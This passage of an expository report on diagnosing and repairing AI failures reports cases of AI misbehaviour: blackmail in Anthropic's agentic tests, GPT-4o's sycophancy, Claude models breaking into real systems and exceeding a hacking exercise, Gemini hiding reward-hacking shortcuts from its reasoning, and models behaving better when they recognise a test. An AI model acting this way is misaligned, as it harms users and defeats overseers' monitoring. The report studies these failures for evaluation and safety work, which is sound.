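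The advice data's different form wasn't enough by itself. Claude had also rewritten every answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and without that step the rate was 19%, close to where it started. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the test-like scenarios, so better answers may explain part of the advice data's advantage.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original tests. That score is stronger evidence for the later models than for Haiku 4.5, because they didn't train on scenarios like the tests.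 Kutasov and colleagues caution that even Opus 4.5's zero doesn't guarantee safety outside the current tests.

### OpenAI's repair of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. The update was meant to improve replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. The second column shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards on difficult test conversations, and the third gives the same change as a reduction in failures.

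| Area | Acceptable replies on the test | Fewer failures on the test | Fewer failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% |

The gain extended to real conversations, but in two areas it was smaller than on the test. Regression to the mean may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its newly created tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models gave poor replies. The old model was therefore likely to score badly on them.

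The figures for real use have weaknesses too. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so small errors in detecting them can change the result a lot. OpenAI also judged the replies by the same written guides it used to teach the model. The 65% figure for self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model.

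Clinicians, who provided a more independent check, found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. GPT-4o is older than the model OpenAI had updated, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings.

Researchers outside OpenAI kept finding failures. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reported in December that British psychologists had received troubling and sometimes dangerous advice from the free version of ChatGPT.

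Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes a larger test from August 2026. The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, using dozens of models from several companies. The models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But when the request was instead for help with a farewell note or a story about suicide, most were still too willing to help, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material.

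Tests and real use also differ in the length of conversations. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations that it had selected as likely to cause failures. Yet Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a later model, showed more delusional behaviour when they gave it more of the earlier conversation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six leading models and also found them weaker when signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly. In a later account of its safety work, OpenAI calls recognising such risks a difficult, long-term challenge.

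### Damage outside the failure region

In OpenAI's other tests of the October update, the share of acceptable replies rose in 12 of 13 categories of prohibited or sensitive content and fell slightly in the other, extremism. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. If the results before and after the update were independent, each of these differences would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the rise in false answers is probably real. A developer who tested only sensitive conversations would have missed this rise, and OpenAI doesn't say what caused it.

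General benchmarks can also miss damage, because fixing one of a model's bad habits may make it rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed this with *shortcuts*, features that go with the right answer in training but not in general. They made pictures of cars for a model to classify as "urban" (such as sedans) or "country" (such as trucks). In training, 95% of the cars of each type had a matching background, such as an alley for urban cars or a forest road for country cars. Independently, 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

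They then tried several ways of removing the shortcuts. One discards training pictures until the chosen groups are equally common. The last three columns of the table show how many points accuracy changes when the background, the object or both no longer match the car.

| Training | Accuracy on usual pictures | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
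| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the backgrounds removed that shortcut but made the model more than three times as dependent on the object. A developer who retested only with unusual backgrounds would have concluded that the repair had worked completely. Balancing both features avoided the problem but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 26 points, probably because it left very little training data. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did much better. It alters the training pictures in a different way for each shortcut and trains a separate final layer on each kind of alteration, but the developer has to know in advance which shortcuts to look for.

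*MiMu* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, suggests why this happens. Its model relied less on a background that hinted at the label when the training pictures also contained a watermark. If shortcuts compete in this way, removing one may make the model rely more on the other.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are more likely to label a picture a cardboard carton if it has a watermark. Training one model to rely less on texture increased the watermark's effect on its carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

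### Searching again after the repair

KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than people do, but researchers trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The attacker got KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop, a mistake amateurs can easily learn to avoid. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its practice games from positions of this kind.

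In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the repaired KataGo. A version from the end of 2023 never lost to the original attacker, but after they trained that attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. They also found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

They then tried a more thorough repair with nine rounds of training. In each round, the program trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved program. By the end, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, but new attackers still beat it.

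| Repair | New attacker | Games the attacker won | Attacker's computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from loop positions | Original attacker, trained further | 92% | 8% |
| Practice from loop positions | Attacker with the two-stone trick | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker, trained further | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 81% | Under 5% |

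Most of the successful attacks still used loops but changed their size or the stones inside them. People find all these versions about equally easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned particular positions without learning the general idea. New games against the old attacker would not have revealed this.

The repairs had some effect. The last attacker's win rate fell to 42% when the program that had been through nine rounds searched much more deeply before each move. Tseng and colleagues' test is also harsher than what most models face, because an attacker that can practise against a program for thousands of games will find weaknesses that ordinary users rarely encounter. It is the right test when somebody has a reason to look for failures, as spammers do with a spam filter.

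After Anthropic's repair, once results on the blackmail tests had improved, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) carried out a new search, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They wrote new simulated workplaces, ran models from six developers in them and read the transcripts. They found other kinds of serious misbehaviour in newer models, including Claude. They adjusted the scenarios to bring out failures in particular models, so the failure rates can't show how often such failures happen in normal use, or whether newer models behave worse overall than the earlier models that resorted to blackmail.

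## Failures that the diagnosis misses

Searching again after a repair can find failures that the first diagnosis missed, as it did with KataGo and Claude. But repeated searches still miss some failures, usually for one of five reasons.

The developer may never have tested the inputs where the failure occurs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from a search for past failures. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases in which the model had broken into real computer systems. The AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case in it. It then widened the search to about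 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

A judge can also mark a bad answer as correct. The judge that Khairy and colleagues used caught 81% of the bad answers in its trial and passed the other 19%. A search guided by failures will then move away from the topics where the judge is weakest.

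Other failures are hard to see in an average score. A model that answers 95% of questions about doses of medicine correctly may get only 40% right among the few about children. Automatic methods often fail to identify such groups, and none of those that Plumb and colleagues compared found even half of the blind spots in models trained on photographs.

The tests may miss a failure because it is rare, because real conversations run longer than the test conversations, or because the model responds differently to something that looks like a test. Earlier training may also have removed the sign that the diagnosis looks for without fixing the failure.

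### The rule of three

When a run of random tests is clean, meaning that it shows no failures, the *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This drops to 5% when np is about 3, since e⁻³ is 0.0498. So after n clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

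If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be confident only that its failure rate is at most 0.3%. Over 10 million uses, that could mean anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. For the developer to be confident of no more than about ten failures in those 10 million uses, the model would have to pass 3 million tests without a failure.

The limit is much looser for any one kind of input. If the 1,000 tests cover 50 kinds equally, each kind gets 20 tests, and a clean result on 20 tests still allows a failure rate of 14%. (The rule gives 15%, because it is slightly off for small samples.)

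The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use and the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only half of them, the limit for 1,000 tests doubles to 0.6%. If the tests come from a benchmark, the limit applies only to requests like those in the benchmark.

### Forecasting failures beyond the tested range

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless reply on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. An ordinary test records one reply and marks it as a pass or a failure, so two requests can both pass even if one has a 1-in-100 chance of a harmful reply and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that a request will produce the bad behaviour, which it calls the request's *elicitation probability*.

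The highest of these probabilities rises with the number of requests, because a larger sample contains more extreme cases. Jones and colleagues forecast how far it will rise.

1. They take a sample of requests and measure the elicitation probability p of each. If the bad behaviour is one particular sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p directly. Otherwise they sample many replies to each request and count the bad ones.
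2. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores. For each one, they work out the share S of requests that score at least that high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
4. They extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. That gives the score to expect from the worst of n requests, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability.

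(The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the upper end takes the *Gumbel* shape, in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. In terms of p, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here is an invented case in which it halves:

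| Requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried 1,000 requests and read one reply to each would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast would still show that 100,000 requests are likely to include one that produces a harmful reply 10% of the time.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, with samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close.

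The forecasts' average error across those settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the model look safer than it is.

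The total risk can be high even if no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-20,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is more than 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, for up to 500,000 requests. Their forecasts from samples of 1,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

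They also tested requests that weren't attempts at misuse. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions like avoiding a shutdown. The most important cases are those where no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability of the bad choice above 50%. In those cases, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

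All these forecasts assume that future requests will come from the same source as the sample. Attackers break this assumption when they adapt to the model, and so do ordinary users who find new uses for it. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the extreme end. If one request in 5,000 is in a language the model handles badly, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, and the line fitted to the other requests contains no information about that language. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, so a forecast for billions of uses goes beyond the evidence.

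The method also needs someone to name the bad behaviour in advance and have a way of recognising it.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was clearly more *sycophantic* than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes how the update passed review.

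The model did generally well on the company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might cause. The company also ran an *A/B test*, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of the old model's users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

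Experts at OpenAI also spent time talking to the model. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

OpenAI released the update, which had good scores and satisfied users, despite a few experts' unfavorable impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

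The A/B test was poorly suited to detect the problem because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. A reply that pleased a user while giving bad advice could therefore score well in both training and testing. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

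This failure wasn't rare, so the rule of three isn't relevant. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company could see that something was wrong. A larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was an expert's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new models early. OpenAI made at least some of these changes. In April it was not yet using its research on emotional reliance in release testing, but by October it was publishing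 results from new tests for emotional reliance.

### Training against the sign of a failure

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for evidence of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that damaged this evidence. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that works only on the grader's test cases. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

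Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a fuller account from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model. Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to 459. A developer who counted only mentions would then have reported an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

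In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The evidence that it also caused the rise in shortcuts is weaker, since a model may find more of them during any long training run. The affected run was also small and did not produce a released model.

The lesson for developers is to train against the failure itself rather than the signs used to detect it. To discourage shortcuts in programming, for instance, a developer can penalise programs that fail hidden test cases and, like Google, not penalise what the model writes in its reasoning. A sign stops being a reliable measurement once a model is trained on it, just as a test question does. Anthropic's blackmail tests lost much of their value as a warning in this way.

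Targeted examples can easily remove the signs of a weakness without fixing the weakness itself. Suppose a developer tries to reduce sycophancy by training a model on replies with all the compliments deleted. The model may stop writing "great question" but still approve of bad plans. If the judge in the retest also looks for compliments, the training will appear to have worked. At least one test for the weakness should therefore not be used to choose or grade the training data.

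### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest (the figures are invented). Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%, while its rate in real use is 5%. Running more of the same tests will make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

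Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". Google considers both this awareness and the possibility that a model scores badly on purpose when it assesses whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use, which can hide a weakness from diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos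 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the evaluation. Either could explain fewer such runs, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found among its transcripts, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real.

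METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. However, they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

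The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions did not change.

The doubt about detection is serious because an assessment that would report "low risk" whether the risk was low or high is weak evidence of low risk. Suppose an assessment gives that result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 58% confident of low risk after seeing the result. One way to measure the 70% figure is to deliberately train faults into models, as Plumb and colleagues did with image models, and count how many the assessment misses.

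### What a miss costs

Passive collection gives every kind of input a share of the new data, including kinds that nobody knows are weak. Targeted collection moves that share to known weaknesses, so a weakness that the diagnosis missed gets less data than it would have under passive collection. It may even get worse, because training on other inputs changes the same parameters.

Developers usually guard against missed failures by choosing some of the training data and some of the test inputs at random. Suppose the diagnosis misses one kind of input that the model fails on, and this kind makes up 3% of both real use and the general data supply. Suppose also that the developer can add 1,000 training examples, and that data aimed at other weaknesses includes no examples of this kind.

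| Plan | Targeted examples | Random examples | Examples from the unseen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0 | 1,000 | 30 |
| All targeted | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One-fifth random | 800 | 200 | 6 |

Six examples are unlikely to repair much. The random tests matter more because they give the developer a chance to find the region. If the learner fails on half of the inputs there, 1.5% of real requests will fail this way, and 200 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. The developer can then collect several hundred examples from the region in the next round, instead of the 30 that random collection would have provided.

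A developer can find a failure without recognising the region it belongs to, though. The 200 tests will contain about three failures from the region on average. If the learner also fails on 10% of everything else, those three will be among about 22 failures, with nothing to show that they belong together. The developer can search for failures similar to each one, as AdaTest does, to see which are part of a larger region of failures.

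The rule of three also determines how large the reserved set of tests should be. The developer picks the smallest failure rate r that would be unacceptable to miss and draws 3/r random tests, or 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Each round needs a new draw, because the old tests have already influenced the training and the learner has changed since it took them. As far as possible, the tests should come from real requests, which look less like tests to the model. Because the same judge grades these tests too, people need to read some of the answers it passed as well as the ones it failed.

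## Repeating the cycle automatically

Each round of repair changes the model's weaknesses, so the next round needs a new diagnosis. KITE repeated parts of the cycle for five rounds, and AuditDM did so for two. Language-model agents can now run the whole cycle without a person, writing the tests, data and code between rounds.

Small errors matter more when the cycle repeats. Suppose each round lowers the model's accuracy outside the failure region by half a point. A test of 1,000 questions can't reliably detect a drop that small, but after ten rounds the loss is five points. Restarting every round from the same original model and changing only the data keeps damage to the model's parameters from building up, though mistakes in the data still can. The model also has to relearn from the new training set whatever it learned in earlier rounds.

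### Tests, bugs and patches

*Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts its procedure from software development, where a programmer traces each failed test to a fault in the code, fixes the fault and rebuilds the program. In the paper's system, ProDa, the training data correspond to the code.

Failures can be traced because the tests and the training data share a source. Language models extract about 228,000 concepts, 187,000 relations between pairs of concepts, and 44,000 chains of reasoning that link several relations from textbooks in 16 subjects.

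1. **Write the tests.** A language model turns chains into 14,072 multiple-choice questions, most with more than one right option. An answer counts only if it includes every right option and no wrong one.
2. **Train.** The learner trains on 160,000 examples, 10,000 per subject, written from the concepts and relations but not the chains.
3. **Classify each failure.** A judge model decides whether the learner lacked a piece of knowledge (a concept gap) or had the pieces and failed to connect them (a reasoning deficit). For Qwen-2.5-7B, it put 1,509 failures in the first class and 3,093 in the second.
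4. **Write a patch.** Each failure leads to 20 new examples. For a concept gap, they contrast the concept with others that the learner might confuse it with. For a reasoning deficit, they spell out the missing steps.
5. **Add old data.** Examples from the first training set fill the remaining places, up to 160,000 again.
6. **Retrain and retest.** Training restarts from the same base model. (Elsewhere the paper describes training the first-round model further instead.)

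In one case, the learner had to explain why too much potassium in the blood stops cells from responding to signals. Its answer left out the role of sodium channels. The judge classified this as a concept gap, and the patch covered how those channels become inactive.

All nine models improved after the patch, by between 0.8 and 32.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, having started at 30.4% because it couldn't follow the answer format. Qwen-3-32B rose from 77.4% to 79.5%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-5.4, which had no training on this material.

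These gains are hard to interpret because the retest used the questions that had produced the patches. The first training set excluded the chains, but a patch for a reasoning deficit trains the model on the chain behind the failed question. A fairer retest would have used chains held back from the diagnosis.

The rule for dividing the data is also flawed, because a subject with few test questions gets few examples, however badly the learner does on it. Each subject's share of the 160,000 examples equals its share of all the failures. Astronomy had only 200 questions, and its share for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 10,000 examples to about 2,500. Five of the nine models got worse at astronomy, including all four Qwen-3 models, two of them by 7 points. With so few questions, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the cut in data.

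### What replay contributes

*Replay* means mixing old training examples into new training to prevent forgetting. Pan and colleagues choose old examples about relations that the patches don't cover, so that the learner keeps training on what it has already learned.

The amount of replay depends on how many questions the learner failed. Qwen-2.5-7B failed 4,804, so its patches contain about 96,000 examples and replay fills the other 40% of the training set. Qwen-3-32B failed fewer, so replay fills about 60%. Llama-3.1-8B failed about 9,800, which would require 196,000 patch examples. That is more than the entire training set, so the rule as written can't have applied to this model.

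On 12 subjects from MMLU, eight of the nine repaired models scored at least as high as the base model. But on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 60.6% to 49.5% in the first round and recovered only to 50.2% after the repair. Replaying textbook examples protects what the first round taught, but there is little reason to expect it to protect a model's ability in Chinese.

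These results don't show how much replay helped, because every repaired model was trained with it and restarting from the base model also limits forgetting. Training another copy with more patch examples in place of the replayed ones could have separated the two effects.

### Choosing what to repair next

*From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs models that edit pictures on request. It compares the learner with a reference model instead of counting failures. About 60% of the categories it selects (three out of five, for example) are those where the learner is furthest behind the reference, and the other 40% or so are those where the learner's own score is lowest.

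A gap between the two models' scores suggests that the task is learnable, since the other model has learned it. A weakness that both models share produces no gap, but it can still be selected through the places reserved for the lowest-scoring categories. Those places can also go to categories where the test is unfair or the task is beyond any current model.

The system then finds new pictures and writes 5,000 examples for each category. This step receives only category labels, quotas and general notes from the diagnosis, which keeps the test pictures out of training. On its five target categories for single-picture editing, FLUX.2 [dev] rose from 1.08 to 3.52 out of 5, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 from 2.83 to 3.21. FLUX.2 had started far behind every other model tested, so almost any training might have helped it, and the main comparison has no control trained on randomly chosen data. Another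 Qwen adapter, aimed at the weak categories of the GEdit benchmark, slightly lowered the score on those categories and lowered the overall benchmark score by 0.19 points.

Both studies report only one round of repair, so they can't show whether gains continue. *From Blind Spots to Gains* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds. Its method, Diagnostic-driven Progressive Evolution, trains models that answer questions about pictures. At the start of each round, a diagnostic model grades the learner on 200 questions in 12 categories, describes its typical mistakes and sets each category's share of the new data. Other agents find or edit pictures, write questions and check them. The learner then trains on this data with reinforcement learning, starting from its state at the end of the previous round. The table shows the learner's average score on 11 benchmarks.

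| Learner | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.6 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 68.0 |

The first round produced 59% of the total gain for the smaller model and 77% for the larger. Gains shrank after that but had not clearly stopped, since the third round added slightly more than the second. Half of the larger model's first-round gain came from a single benchmark, MMStar.

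After three rounds, the smaller model scored 40.9 on questions about scientific charts with the diagnosis and 36.7 without it, about where it began. On a mathematics benchmark, the difference was only half a point. The diagnosis is imprecise because 200 questions leave about 17 per category, and a score on 17 questions has a standard error of up to 12 points. Some changes in the data mix between rounds were probably responses to noise.

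### Measuring the agents

Two benchmarks measure how well an agent improves training data when everything else stays fixed. In *RSIBench-Data*, four agents each tried to improve the same base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on six tasks. Each run had up to 16 hours and $500 of training. The agent could read the results of every attempt before designing the next dataset, and it submitted one trained version at the end.

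| Task | Base model | Best agent | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 12% | 46% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 33% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 22% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 9% (GPT-5.6-sol) | 1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61% | 65% (GPT-5.6-sol) | 52% |
| AIME 2026 | 30% | 53% (GPT-5.6-sol) | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1% | 20% (GPT-5.6-sol) | 6% |

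The submitted version beat the base model in 20 of 24 runs. The median run used only $63 and 6.6 hours.

Neither benchmark grades an agent's diagnosis directly, so the nearest measure is whether later datasets improve on earlier ones. In *RSIBench-Data*, a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs (58%), which is no evidence that the feedback helped. If the agents had learned nothing and every attempt were equally likely to be the best, a later attempt would beat the first 75% of the time in a run of four, and the median run had four or five. Ties would lower that expected figure somewhat. Of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended with a worse one and 5 ended with one that matched it.

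Some individual changes clearly helped. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 made eight datasets that never scored above 15%, then changed its approach and reached 55%. An agent therefore needs to keep its best version and detect when small revisions aren't working.

In a separate experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to train Kimi K2.6 to be better at fixing software. The original model scored 33%, and the best version the agent trained scored 22%. The agent had trained that version on one example for one step, intending to change almost nothing. It should have scored about the same as the original, so chance or some difference in how the two versions were run probably explains part of the gap.

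*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models three runs on each of three tasks. Each run had 24 hours on one chip and at most 20 rounds, and every round started from the same model. In 61 of 63 runs, a later dataset beat the first. Chance would explain much of that count, but not the average gains of 8.1, 6.5 and 4.9 points on the three tasks. Some first datasets were poor, though. Kimi-3's best run on tool use started at 68.1, below the 70.5 that random examples gave.

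### Strategies that did not transfer

Yuan and colleagues also scored each run's best version on a second test that the agent never saw. The table gives the range of the seven agents' average scores.

| Task | Baseline | Expert | Agents | Baseline, hidden test | Expert, hidden test | Agents, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
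| Finding relevant passages | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| Learning new facts | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

In the first task, the agents had to clean a dataset that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, while the expert started from the clean data. About half or less of the agents' lead over random data carried over to the hidden test. In the third task, the agents wrote examples to teach later facts to a model trained on text from before 1931. The hidden test checked whether the model retained older facts, and on average it mostly did. All seven agents matched or beat the expert at teaching new facts, but the expert used only keywords and hand-written rules.

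The agents' results were worst on passage retrieval. Every agent's data beat the random data on the visible test but did worse than the random data on the hidden one. Of the seven agents, GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest visible score and the lowest hidden score, so a developer who saw only the visible scores would have chosen the worst agent. The expert's data improved both scores, which shows that raising the visible score didn't require lowering the hidden one. The agents had adjusted their data to the five visible collections of passages over as many as 20 rounds, and those adjustments lowered performance on the five hidden collections.

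The researchers also had two of the models predict each score before training. On the passage task, GPT-5.6-Sol's predictions were off by 0.6 points on average and Kimi-3's by 1.6. Once scores level off, repeating the last score would also come close, so this is weak evidence that the models could predict how their data would affect scores.

### When tests, data and grades share a mistake

People still make most of the decisions that direct these loops. They choose the tests, the list of categories, the budget and the number of rounds, and decide whether a gain in one place is worth a loss in another. In *No Second Run*, people also approved each fix. People check much less of what happens inside the loops. For example, He et al. had three experts review a random 10% of their test items.

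That allows an error that the loop can't detect. Suppose a language model extracts a false claim from a textbook passage for ProDa. The mistake then enters both the answer key and the material for the training data. A learner that gives the right answer is marked wrong, the judge reports a concept gap, and the system writes 20 examples that teach the mistake. After training on them, the learner gives the false answer on the retest and its score rises.

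If 1% of the answer keys were wrong and Qwen-2.5-7B failed all of those questions, the faulty questions would account for about 140 of its 4,804 failures and add 2,800 bad examples to the next training set. Pan and colleagues show that their benchmark ranks models much as 11 established ones do, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence for the benchmark as a whole, but it would be unlikely to reveal errors in 1% of the answer keys.

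The other loops have similar overlaps. Jia and colleagues had three models rate the generated questions, all of them among the four models that had helped write them. The average rating was between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 in every round. In the image-editing system, one Gemini model plans the data and another judges the results, so a visual error that both miss would never be targeted for repair.

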